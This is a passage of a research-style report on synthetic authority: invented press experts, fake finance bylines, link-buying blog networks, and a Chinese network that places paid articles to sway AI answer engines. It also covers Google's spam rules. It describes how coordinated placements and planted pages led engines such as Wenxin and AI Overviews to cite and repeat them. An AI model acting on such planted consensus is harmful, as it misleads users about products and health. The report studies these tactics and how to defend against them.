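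Waugh also had some of the advice checked. Robert Collins, a pest controller quoted 59 times, recommended essential oils for getting rid of rats. The British Pest Control Association had no record of Collins as a professional. Its technical manager, Niall Gallagher, said the oils don't work and people who rely on ineffective methods give the rats time to breed.

### A list of names and a sample of articles

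In *Named* (January 2026), Waugh listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. He included only people who did not appear to exist, and left out real people who lacked the knowledge they claimed. He invited anyone who thought their inclusion was unfair to get in touch.

A few operators account for much of the total. MyJobQuote and two related companies had used more than 20 fake experts, and MyJobQuote's 600 articles probably make up more than half of the 1,000. That fits the view in Influence's *The rise of fake experts is undermining trust in media* (2026), a comment piece for the PR trade, that a small number of agencies are doing the damage. But a list built from tips and searches for known names will be dominated by the most prolific offenders, and someone who invents one expert for three articles may never be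 noticed.

A list like this also cannot show how common the practice is, because it leaves out the genuine experts. Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, came closer to measuring a rate. They worked with NeoMam, which searched *The Sun*, the *Daily Express*, the *Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Star* for phrases such as "expert warns" and "expert recommends" and took the 50 most recent articles from each. All the articles were from 2025 or late 2024.

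In those 250 articles, 24 experts (9.6%) did not exist, were impossible to verify online or had no name. These groups differ, since an unnamed expert could be real. One article, for example, quoted only an unnamed "pilot" on the best time to book a flight.

The figure also changed after publication. *Rise of fake spokespeople* (van Bokhoven, 2026) gave it as 27 the day after the research appeared. Waugh and Ponsford removed at least one name, Jessica Leoni, a relationships expert for the dating site Illicit Encounters, after the company objected. They had found that porn actresses also used Leoni's photograph. The company said it had not supplied the picture and that Leoni's expertise came from 14 years in the business. A member of its PR staff was behind Leoni's comments.

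Another company, Global Work and Travel, conceded that its much-quoted travel writer, Jessie Chambers, was "an editorial byline and representative voice" for the knowledge of its staff. If so, the advice came from people who knew the subject, but readers still believed that a particular traveller had given it.

NeoMam's own write-up, *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press*, puts the share of experts who could not be verified much higher, at 33%. Its definition also covers real people with no evidence of the expertise they claimed, such as a digital marketer posing as a gardener. If both figures describe the same 250 articles, roughly 60 experts fit only the wider definition. The share was 46% in home and gardening sections and 15% in finance.

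Neither percentage applies to the British press as a whole. Press Gazette chose the five titles because they had already published fakes, and the search phrases pick out a type of article that PR companies often supply. A random sample of news stories would probably contain far fewer fakes. However, NeoMam's checks would miss an invented expert with a LinkedIn page, a company profile and a plausible career, and Byrne says the best profiles are almost undetectable.

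### Finance writers whom nobody could verify

Waugh's *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities* (May 2026) examined four freelances who wrote whole articles instead of supplying quotes. They covered cryptocurrency and had written over 1,000 articles for more than 30 outlets, including *Forbes* and Investing.com. None responded to requests to prove their identity, and none of the publications could vouch for them. One editor had emailed regularly with one of the four, Reuben Jackson, but had never managed to arrange a video call.

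All four had promoted cryptocurrencies linked to MarketAcross, a PR firm for the blockchain industry. An old website for the most prolific of them, Nikolai Kuznetsov, listed the same address as InboundJunction, a company with the same founders as MarketAcross. Its managing partner, Itai Elizur, replied that the firm employs no journalists and that its employees do not operate the profiles. Elizur added that the activity appeared to be years old and that the company was suing two former employees who might be behind the allegations.

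Waugh (2026), in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, questioned whether four more writers existed in September. One was Sadie Ann Williamson, who claimed to have worked for Deloitte and coached at a rugby club in Auckland. PPC Land's *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (2026) reports that neither organisation had any record of Williamson. InboundJunction had cited Williamson's coverage of one of its clients as part of a campaign that produced 117 articles. This shows that the firm took credit for the coverage, but not that it wrote the articles.

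Waugh wrote only that he could not verify the eight. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* that the first four "strongly appear to be fake", while PPC Land described the bylines as apparently representing real people. The false employment history is good evidence that Williamson's biography is untrue, but a real person writing under a pen name could also have made it up.

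The AI label also doesn't fit much of this work. Kuznetsov's first article dates from 2015, and an anonymous crypto journalist told Waugh that the first four writers appeared during the boom in new coins between 2016 and 2019. Language models could not yet write a publishable finance column, so people must have written those articles, even if software later made the portraits.

AI seems to have expanded an existing trade in fake experts. Shelby Bridges, head of user experience at Qwoted, said spam began to grow rapidly with ChatGPT's release. Waugh first thought of fake experts as an AI problem, but told NeoMam he increasingly blamed newsrooms that make junior reporters produce ten stories a day.

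### What publishers and sourcing services changed

Publishers mostly responded by deleting articles. Within days of the first report, Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and the *Express*, was removing stories, and Yahoo News had deleted or amended more than a dozen. The BBC also removed an article, according to Ponsford's *PR industry alarmed at rise of fake commenters exposed by Press Gazette* (2025). After the MyJobQuote report, Cision took down dozens of the company's press releases, which had also appeared on Google News. Deleting an article removes the link along with the quote, so the client loses any ranking credit from that link. *The Sun* deleted only five of the seven articles that Waugh and Ponsford flagged in the February sample.

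Some journalists now check their sources before publication. Rosie Taylor, a freelance journalist, received three near-identical replies to one request, all with the same headshot, and now phones any expert she doesn't already know or trust. Ponsford's *Press Gazette Reality Wars investigation recognised by Paul Foot Awards* (2026) reports that Yahoo News makes its writers fill in a form with LinkedIn and website links for each new interviewee. The form is a weaker check than a call because an impostor can create both the LinkedIn profile and the website. Calls can fail too. The *Telegraph* withdrew an interview with a supposedly rich banker who had deceived its reporter about his identity.

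Publishers also started keeping lists of sources they trust. Reach moved to a short whitelist of approved experts, which it admitted was "not ideal", and later compiled a directory of trusted PR agencies. PRWeek's *Fake AI 'experts'*, a podcast with Reach's chief content officer, David Higgerson, discussed Reach's plan to consider blocking emails from domains it distrusts. Blocking alone would have limited effect because the three linked agencies kept changing their email addresses. Approving agencies isn't foolproof either, because Higgerson says well-established ones have also sent out fake quotes. A list of approved sources also shuts out honest newcomers, as the trusted seeds in TrustRank do.

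Waugh's *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation* (2026) reports that Britain's two main PR trade bodies urged journalists to look up PR people on their public membership registers. Membership is voluntary, so many honest PR people will not be listed, and a listing is evidence of the PR person's credibility, not the expert's.

Sourcing services now screen their users more strictly. Pressflow, a small British service, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge of sign-ups. Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts, and blocks about 50 sign-ups a day, according to Waugh's *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (2026). Qwoted also gave users a tool for detecting AI text, then restricted it for people pitching to journalists. Its chief executive, Dan Simon, said that "bad actors" were rewriting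 their replies until the tool scored them as fully human. Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification predicts that people will do this once they can test themselves against the rule used to judge them.

There are some signs that exposure works on the names exposed. No news outlet had quoted Santini again by June 2025, and MyJobQuote stopped sending out expert advice after 3 December. Higgerson said that many of the examples reporters were still finding predated Reach's stricter policies. The evidence for the whole industry is less encouraging. In September 2026, Waugh's *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* reported that "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", who represented a seller of paint-by-numbers kits, had appeared more than 30 times in recent months. Qwoted removed the profile after finding its details false, and Nicolaou did not respond to requests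 to prove her identity. Nobody has repeated the February sample, so any change in the rate is unknown.

Identity checks also don't catch real people who lend their names to a brand. Waugh (2026), in *More than 100 Harry and Meghan stories 'came from online casinos'*, found royal commentators, including Princess Diana's former butler Paul Burrell, speaking on behalf of gambling companies. All of them would pass a phone check. The articles began in 2022 and have become more frequent in recent months, possibly because link builders are turning to real people as invented ones become riskier, or possibly just because royal stories get clicks.

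### Whether the links raised anyone's rank

Waugh describes the casino links as potentially worth millions and says the buyers want better positions in Google. The former Peaches and Screams employee gave the same motive. Both accounts are good evidence of what the companies hoped for, but nobody measured whether their rankings improved.

Byrne argues that Google's decision to penalise fake author profiles proves that profiles affect ranking. But Google made that change in its handbook for quality raters, whose scores do not change the rankings of individual pages. The number of links is also uncertain, because Press Gazette counted articles, some of which only name the company, while others may use a "nofollow" link.

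MyJobQuote might rank well even without links from articles quoting Fiona Jenkins, since it has more than 35,000 mostly positive reviews on Trustpilot and claims 50,000 paying advertisers. In December 2025, several publishers removed articles about the company at around the same time, which offered a rare chance to test this. A researcher could have tracked MyJobQuote's positions for a fixed set of searches before and after the deletions, and compared them with those of rival trades websites that had lost no links.

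## Mapped networks: paid articles and the AI answers that cite them

Nobody tracked MyJobQuote's rankings as it lost its links, but Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) recorded what happened when they bought links for their own websites. In *Purchased Fame*, they also used these purchases to trace the sellers.

They bought 12 packages of links for $6 to $86 each and built a website to receive each one. For every site they registered a recently expired domain, restored an old version of its pages from the Internet Archive and left it alone for at least four months, so that the sellers would see an ordinary website and any effect of the change of owner would have time to settle.

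The cheapest packages consisted mainly of fake user profiles on other people's sites, each containing a link. Most other packages came from private blog networks, groups of websites that a seller runs to place links for paying customers. Each link sits in a blog post of several hundred words on a related subject. Unlike a link farm, a blog network serves many customers and is designed to look like a set of unconnected blogs.

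On Google, even the most expensive packages brought no visible improvement, and two of the four sites that received them fell. On Bing, four of the 12 sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a search. Both results are tentative because the team had no untouched sites for comparison and Google repeatedly blocked the team's automated searches.

### Following the customers

A blog network has to link to its customers, and researchers can use those links to find the rest of the network. Van Goethem and colleagues started with 50 sites that had linked to theirs and followed the outgoing links to likely customers. They then looked up which other sites linked to the same customers. This turned up 1,027 sites, and they judged by hand that 252 of them belonged to blog networks. Repeating the process from those 252 sites produced 52,777 candidates, too many to inspect, so they trained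 a classifier.

The first version of the classifier used features of the pages, such as how similar they looked. About 88% of the sites it flagged were blog-network sites, and it found 74% of the blog-network sites in the labelled set. When the team added features based on which sites linked to the same customers, both figures rose above 98%. The final classifier flagged 3,552 sites. The team checked a tenth of them by hand and found six mistakes.

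Pages on these sites had a median of 833 words, against 395 on other sites, probably because SEO guides recommend long articles. Their length would have misled anyone who used it to judge effort. About 78% of the domains seem to have had an earlier owner, compared with 48% of the others, so many came with a reputation earned by someone else. The 12,848 customers included more health sites than a random sample of popular websites did. These were mostly businesses, such as a plastic surgery clinic, or questionable operations, such as online pharmacies.

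Sellers tried to hide which sites belonged together by spreading them over many servers and concealing the registration details. The team instead linked any two sites that shared at least 12 customers. This produced 108 clusters containing nearly two thirds of the flagged sites, with 540 sites in the largest. The method would merge two sellers into one if enough customers bought from both.

The income estimates are less reliable. One seller, SEO Ways, gained 796 customers in a month, which at its lowest price of $150 comes to more than $110,000. For another, Marketing1on1, Van Goethem and colleagues multiplied 3,520 new links by the lowest package price of $49 to get $172,480. Every package includes at least ten links, so if the 3,520 are links and not customers, the income could be a tenth of that, less than the $30,880 they estimate the network cost to run.

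### One owner behind many invented authors

Language models have since removed most of the cost of filling such sites. He and Govindan looked for shared owners among the machine-written sites they had identified, partly by comparing AdSense IDs, which tell Google whom to pay for a page's ads. Of the machine-written sites, 17.3% shared an ID, compared with 8.8% of the others.

The largest group had 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site covered one narrow topic, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait and a generic biography. The sites had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, more than 290,000 in all. A person writing one post a day would need almost 23 years to write as many as the smallest site had. To a visitor, each site looks like a specialist's work, and only the shared ID shows that one business runs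 all 18.

A second group of 32 sites looked identical and ran on the same source code. They had no advertisements or affiliate links, and so no obvious income, but all of them linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links. Van Goethem and colleagues had bought one of their packages from SAPE for $72, and the site that received it was one of the two that fell in Google's rankings.

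These methods catch careless owners but would miss someone who opens a separate advertising account for every site and varies the software. Shared software also proves little by itself, because many unrelated people use the same popular tools. For the 32 sites, the matching code and the links to one network's customers together make a strong case.

### Two purchased articles

A seller who wants to influence AI answers can open accounts on platforms that search engines already index instead of building websites. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped such an operation on three Chinese platforms. Bilibili is a video site that also hosts articles, Baijiahao is the search company Baidu's self-publishing platform, and 360kuai is a news service run by Qihoo 360. Baidu and Qihoo 360 also run AI answer engines.

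The researchers paid a commercial GEO vendor for two articles about a company that did not exist. An account on Bilibili and one on 360kuai published them. These are the only articles in the study that the researchers know were paid for, and they inferred everything else starting from these two.

1. Software collected an account's past articles, and a language model picked out possible client names from the titles.
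2. The researchers' system kept a name only if it belonged to one specific business or product, if the article was selling it, and if ordinary writers rarely mentioned it.
3. It searched each platform for the name and recorded every account that had used it in a title.
4. It admitted an account to the network if its latest article dated from 2025 or later and it showed at least one sign of coordination. The signs were posting for two or more clients, copying a title that another account had used for the same client, and posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
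5. It then treated admitted accounts as new starting points.

The researchers had no purchased article on Baijiahao, so they began the search there with client names from Bilibili. On each platform they stopped when new searches found few new accounts. By then they had included 3,755 accounts. They estimate that these are 66% of the accounts that name searches could reach on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai.

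One annotator checked the admission rule on 72 Bilibili accounts. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network, but also five of the seven that did not. Its precision was 92.3%, only slightly above the 90.3% that accepting all 72 would have given. The check shows that the rule misses few network accounts, but it hardly tests whether the rule excludes accounts outside the network, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Accounts can also end up in one network because a client hired two vendors, so the 3,755 accounts may not all have the same operator.

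The number of placements is even less certain. Tang and colleagues collected the articles of 1,985 accounts, leaving out genuine news outlets, and counted 466,357 placements. Only 11% have an identified client's name in the title. The rest were counted because of the title's wording, a text classifier or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels, but much of that agreement could be luck. A measure that allows for chance put it at 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The researchers call their totals lower bounds because the search missed accounts, but wrongly included accounts and articles wrongly labelled as placements inflate the totals.

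### Accounts with nine followers

Few people read the network's Bilibili accounts directly. The median account had nine followers, against 913 for the few genuine news outlets in the same data, though Baijiahao accounts typically had thousands. For two thirds of the main Bilibili accounts, the first article published was a paid placement. One account, with a news-style name and three followers, had published 915 articles for 44 clients, and an AI answer engine cited it in reply to a question about private hospitals.

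According to Tang and colleagues, the accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts and mix in reposted news so their pages resemble trade publications. The researchers measured this only in part. On Baijiahao, 11.5% of network accounts had names styled like news outlets, compared with 5.0% of the accounts the rule rejected.

Of the placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promote ordinary goods and services such as bicycles, cosmetics and exam courses, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. Health products make up 17% of the placements for lesser-known clients. In 448 placements, 176 accounts used near-identical titles about which brand of liver-support tablets is best. An AI answer engine cited an article that ranks liver products for people with fatty liver. The writer ends by advising patients to choose a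 brand with clear clinical data, naming the client as an example, and to keep taking it.

Most new placements are ranked lists of this kind. On the main Bilibili accounts, lists and other articles that answer a buyer's question grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI assistants added web search. The older accounts changed little, and new accounts supplied most of the lists.

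To test for synchronised posting, Tang and colleagues measured what share of an account's active weeks for a client overlapped with another account's posts for the same client. On Bilibili, the figure for the median client was 61.5%. They then shifted each account's calendar by a random number of weeks, which keeps its posting rhythm but breaks any link to the timing of other accounts, and the figure dropped to 29.4%. The overlap was greater than chance at the 5% level for 98 of 175 clients, when about nine would be expected by chance alone.

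Posting within a day of other accounts was also one of the criteria for including an account in the network, so the test is partly circular. When the researchers removed the accounts included only for that reason, 101 of 174 clients still passed. The pattern was much weaker on Baijiahao, and on 360kuai no client passed after a correction for running many tests.

A product launch or shopping festival would not explain the copying between platforms, though it could also make independent reviewers post in the same week. Of the 1,394 Bilibili placements that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49% did so within an hour. The most active pair of accounts on different platforms shared 737 titles, and 99% of the copies appeared within an hour of each other.

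### What the AI answer engines cited

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI answer engines the buyers' questions behind these articles. They used nine questions about products and services to measure citations, and 14 others to measure how often eight of the engines named the client. They also checked how often the answers named a control, a category-leading brand outside the network.

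They could not be sure which cited pages came from the network, so they counted at three levels.

- **Strict**, 4.5% of the 1,580 pages. A network account is the author.
- **Extended**, 7.2%. This adds pages whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account, and so catches copies on other sites.
- **Broad**, 20%. This adds every page that names the client, including any independent newspaper report.

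Some matches were real news reports or coincidences, and removing them lowers the first two figures to 3.9% and 5.8%. The broad figure is an upper limit, because a well-known client would also attract honest coverage. All three figures cover only questions that the network's articles were written to answer, so the network's share of AI answers in general must be far smaller.

| Engine | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the category leader |
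|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

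Baidu's engine is unusual in taking 27% of its citations from Baidu's own platform, where the network has accounts. Most of the other engines found the network's articles as copies on news portals. ChatGPT cited the network only at the broad level, where all the coverage might be honest. The researchers accessed ChatGPT through an interface running models from 2024.

The answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the category leaders 68% of the time. The three answers an engine gives to one question tend to be alike, so the 334 answers amount to far fewer independent observations. After the researchers allowed for that, the gap could have been anywhere from 37 percentage points in the leaders' favour to 7 in the clients' favour, which is too uncertain to show that the clients are named less often than the leaders.

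The number of placements a client had bought also did not predict how often answers named it. This test covered only 14 clients, all heavy publishers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers therefore tried 40 more clients, sorted into four groups by volume. Answers named them in 11, 11, 5 and 13 cases out of about 30 per group, with no trend. The rate depended instead on the client's category. In five categories, including exam preparation, at least 79% of answers named the client, while in four, including cat food, at most 17% did.

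This could mean that a few articles are enough, that the articles do nothing, or that struggling brands buy more of them, which would hide a real benefit. Tang and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart, because they observed the placements and did not assign them. Answers also named the client 59% of the time when a cited page did and 15% when none did, but a popular brand would turn up in both places without paying anybody. Comparing clients with category leaders does not show how the clients would have fared without the placements. Finding that out would require buying articles for a random half of a set of unknown products and comparing the two halves.

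The engines varied in how they handled the network's promotion. The network had promoted one bicycle brand as the king in a made-up hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated this in two of three answers, while Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. Asked about a stock-advice firm in the network, the engines mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, although some also cited network articles defending it. But when the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers recommended at least one that advertises through the network.

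### The watch that did not exist

The best evidence that placements can cause an AI recommendation comes from television. On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster promoted a nonexistent smartwatch, the Apollo-9, on its annual consumer-rights gala. According to the China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese media, an industry insider did this at the broadcaster's request using the Liqing GEO Optimization System. Within days, AI assistants were recommending the watch. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, reports that it outranked real products on AI-generated lists of "top picks".

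Nobody else had any reason to write about the Apollo-9, so the recommendations must have come from the planted material. But the programme chose to show only this one product, and viewers did not learn how many attempts had failed.

The China Media Project attributes this kind of manipulation to hidden instructions, whereas CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's English-language channel, describes vendors publishing large numbers of promotional articles on major platforms. CGTN's explanation is more plausible because it matches the network that Tang and colleagues mapped, and because hidden instructions rarely worked in laboratory tests, while several agreeing sources often did.

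Chinese law already required advertisements to be identifiable, and a 2024 enforcement guide applied that rule to online articles that promote products, so an unlabeled placement can be illegal even if it is accurate. On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, the second such campaign in two years according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* reproduces the regulator's notice in English. The notice lists "malicious marketing" through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning, alongside tampering with training data. It also covers people who sell tools and tutorials for the purpose, and AI services that fail to cross-check the sources they cite.

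In July, the regulator reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over six million items (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026). In September, it reported action against another 49,000 accounts in the second phase (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, 2026). Neither bulletin gives a separate figure for GEO, so the totals, which also cover violent videos and face-swapping, do not show how many vendors the regulator stopped.

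### A change of format

The network's output changed after the broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example. Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Part of the fall may have come before the broadcast, because the comparison starts three months earlier. Among 135 accounts that were busy both before and after, 81 cut their share of rankings, though the median account changed little. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

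The bicycle brand kept using rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 new placements took other forms. Many were supposed corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. Most came from accounts that had posted rankings for the brand in August.

Tang and colleagues note that the switch coincided with the regulator's September bulletin, which they say names GEO marketing. The Chinese text that Xinhua carried does not mention GEO, although the April notice does. This makes the bulletin a weaker explanation for the switch, and they had claimed only that the timing matched. The client may have ordered something new.

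### Why the pattern outlasted the wording

Vendors can reword titles and articles at almost no cost, and text detectors already miss several of the 2026 models. But clients pay to have their names repeated in many articles, on many accounts, over many months. The bicycle brand's 1,185 placements had 716 different titles, but they came from 188 accounts that kept posting about the brand.

Hiding such a network would take more accounts. Suppose a vendor has 40 clients and publishes articles for each on 20 accounts. If every account serves eight clients, the vendor needs 100 accounts. If each account serves only one client, to avoid the sign that Tang and colleagues look for first, it needs 800. The vendor would also have to spread the articles out over time and stop copying them between platforms within minutes. Blog networks are also hard to hide, because they have to link to their customers.

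The strength of this protection depends on the price of an account, and accounts seem to be cheap for the network. More than half of the accounts that joined in 2025 had published no placement in the 60 days before the data ended.

Tang and colleagues' evidence that coordination persisted is also partly a product of their method. They included accounts because they were coordinated, so their data would miss any vendor who had learned to avoid coordination. A fairer test would be to order new articles from several vendors and check whether the accounts that publish them meet the same rule for inclusion. The researchers bought articles only once.

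They recommend that AI answer engines treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source. This would address the weakness that false consensus exploits, but they did not test it. An engine that reads ten articles on a question does not have the accounts' posting histories. The platforms do, but they would still need people to review the results, because 51 of the accounts that met the rule were genuine news outlets running sponsored articles.

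## Enforcement record: Google's spam rules and their effect

China's internet regulator acted against accounts and removed articles. Google can't do this across the web, but it can lower a site's position in its results or leave the site out, which can ruin a business that depends on search visitors. It takes these steps under published spam policies, three of which apply directly to synthetic authority. Those three cover links, mass-produced content and second-hand web addresses.

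### What the three rules forbid

Google's link spam rule covers links to or from a site that are created mainly to manipulate rankings, so it applies to sellers as well as buyers. Google's examples include links exchanged for cash, free products or other links, contracts that require a partner to link, and press releases whose clickable words repeat a search phrase. Invented experts are not on the list. A company that gave newspapers a fictional gardener's tips mainly to obtain links would break the rule, but the only thing visible to Google's software would be a newspaper linking to a company it had quoted.

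Scaled content abuse means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. Google's examples include using generative AI to produce many pages without adding value, automatically rewording or translating other sites' text, and stitching together passages from several pages. Another is spreading the output over several sites to hide how much there is. The group of 18 sites that He and Govindan describe, each with its own fictitious author, might fall under that last example.

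Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and reusing it mainly to raise the search ranking of content that offers visitors little. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), nobody does this by accident, and a new, original site at an old address is fine. A change of owner is therefore not enough to identify abuse. Nearly half of the ordinary domains in Van Goethem and colleagues' data also seemed to have had an earlier owner.

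### Why using AI is not itself an offence

Google's older content rule depended on automation, and *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) traces how it changed. In April 2022, Google narrowed its rule against automatically generated content to material intended to manipulate rankings, though John Mueller was still telling site owners that text from machine-learning tools broke the guidelines. In February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google stated that appropriate use of AI was acceptable. The March 2024 rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages. Google explained that it was no longer always clear whether low-quality content came purely from automation.

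A ban on AI text would have needed a reliable detector, and free detectors miss text from several 2026 models. The ban would also have penalized experts who carefully correct an AI draft, while sparing content farms that use human writers.

But purpose is no easier to observe than expertise. A site with thousands of short, similar pages could be spam or a set of bus timetables. Rijo notes that Google has never disclosed a page count, publishing rate or ratio that triggers the rule. Vagueness has some advantages, because publishers adapt to rules they can see, as Hardt and colleagues' model predicts. If the limit were 1,000 pages a month, many sites would publish just under that number. But vagueness also prevents honest publishers from checking in advance whether they are safe.

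The rule also applies only to large numbers of pages. A supplement company that publishes a dozen accurate articles under an invented liver specialist's name does not break it. Google's separate policy on scams might apply because it covers deliberately false information about a business, but its examples include much cruder frauds, such as impostor sites and fake customer support.

### Software and human reviewers

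Google says its software finds most spam automatically. That software includes SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that runs all the time. A spam update is an announced improvement to such systems. Google's employees handle some of the remaining spam through manual actions, which Google explains to site owners in its *Manual actions report*.

| | Automated detection | Manual action |
|---|---|---|
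| Who decides | SpamBrain and other software | A human reviewer at Google |
| Notice to the owner | None | A message that describes the problem and the affected pages |
| What the owner can do | Remove the spam and wait, usually for months | Fix every affected page and request a review, which usually takes days or weeks |

Since December 2024, Google has also rejected ads that lead to pages it has removed from search through a manual action, so a company cannot simply buy Google ads to replace the visitors those pages lost.

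Google can respond to bought links through its software or through a manual action. In its guidance on spam updates, Google warns that when its software removes the effect of spammy links, the site permanently loses any benefit they brought, so cleaning up may bring no improvement. A manual action can go further and remove some or all of the buyer's site from the results. To end it, the buyer has to ask the linking sites to delete or tag the links, then use a Google tool to disavow those that remain.

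This difference affects how well the rule deters buyers. In an invented example, a package of links costs $100 and, if Google misses it, brings in $1,000 before subtracting that cost. If Google only ignores the links it catches, buying is profitable when more than 10% of packages go undetected. If Google also imposes a penalty that costs the buyer $5,000, buying is profitable only when more than 85% go undetected.

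### From Panda to the updates of 2026

Google's best-known clean-ups were Panda in 2011 and Penguin in 2012. Panda demoted sites with thin or copied content, including many content farms, and Penguin demoted sites that bought links or stuffed pages with keywords. Google estimated that Panda noticeably affected nearly 12% of US searches and Penguin about 3% of English searches. Both later became part of the core ranking systems, and since 2016 Penguin has mostly discounted bad links instead of demoting whole sites. Marketers still compare new updates to Panda. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) applies the name to Google's November 2026 core update (a broad change to ranking), in which template-built sections of sites lost visibility.

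By early 2024 some companies were publishing AI text in very large amounts. The Decoder reports that TS2 Space, a Polish satellite-internet provider, had published more than 300,000 AI-written blog articles since February 2023. On 5 March 2024 Google announced the rules on scaled content, expired domains and borrowed site reputation, and began a spam update and a core update the same day. More spam updates followed, and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) lists most of them with dates. *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the latest began on 8 December 2026.

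| Spam update | Dates | Length of rollout |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 5 to 20 March | 15 days |
| June 2024 | 20 to 27 June | 7 days |
| December 2024 | 19 to 26 December | 7 days |
| August 2025 | 26 August to 22 September | 27 days |
| March 2026 | 24 to 25 March | 19.5 hours |
| June 2026 | 24 to 26 June | 2 days |
| August 2026 | 18 to 21 August | Under 3 days |
| September 2026 | 24 September to 8 October | 13 days 16 hours |
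| December 2026 | From 8 December | One to two weeks expected |

A rollout's length indicates little about its effect. Google called the March, June and September 2026 updates "a normal spam update", although one took less than a day and another almost two weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*). Google would not disclose what share of searches the March update affected, though it had disclosed this for Panda and Penguin (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026, *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)*).

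Three of the five 2026 updates reportedly did not target link spam. Search Engine Roundtable reports this for the March update. *Google's June 2026 Spam Update* (Sumit, 2026), an agency's blog post, attributes the same statement about the June update to Google. For August, the claim comes from a consultant, who reasoned that Google handles link spam in separate updates. The last update Search Engine Roundtable lists with "link spam" in its name began in December 2022, more than two years before Press Gazette first exposed invented experts.

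So the March, June and August updates probably had little effect on the trading of quotations for links. Google may still have acted against it, because its software runs between updates and its reviewers can issue manual actions at any time. But those actions have no public dates, so outsiders cannot compare rankings before and after them.

### A hot-dog contest that never happened

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his little-visited personal website. It ranked him first in an imaginary South Dakota contest, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had let him use their names. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. He also posted a page about made-up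 police officers who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview included praise of a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland for directing traffic with hoops.

These were very easy targets. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data show almost no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain had hardly any competition. A question about fatty liver disease would bring up pages from hospitals and health authorities. Even a little competition may be enough to defeat a planted page. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris, the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. That would fit Chen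 and colleagues' finding that several agreeing sources influence a model's answer more than one does, though this is a single case.

Germain's findings on health and money matter more than the hot dog example. He said AI answers had drawn on a fake study a company had posted about its medical product, and on sponsored articles for financial advice. He gave no count of such cases, so the interview is evidence that companies use the method but not of how often it works.

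### The rules reach AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google changed its definition of spam. The old definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly". The new one adds attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced (Ticong, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, 2026). The change came three months after Germain's test. A post by the marketing agency SEO Sherpa, *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole* (2026), cites the test to explain why Google needed the change, but the timing alone does not establish a connection.

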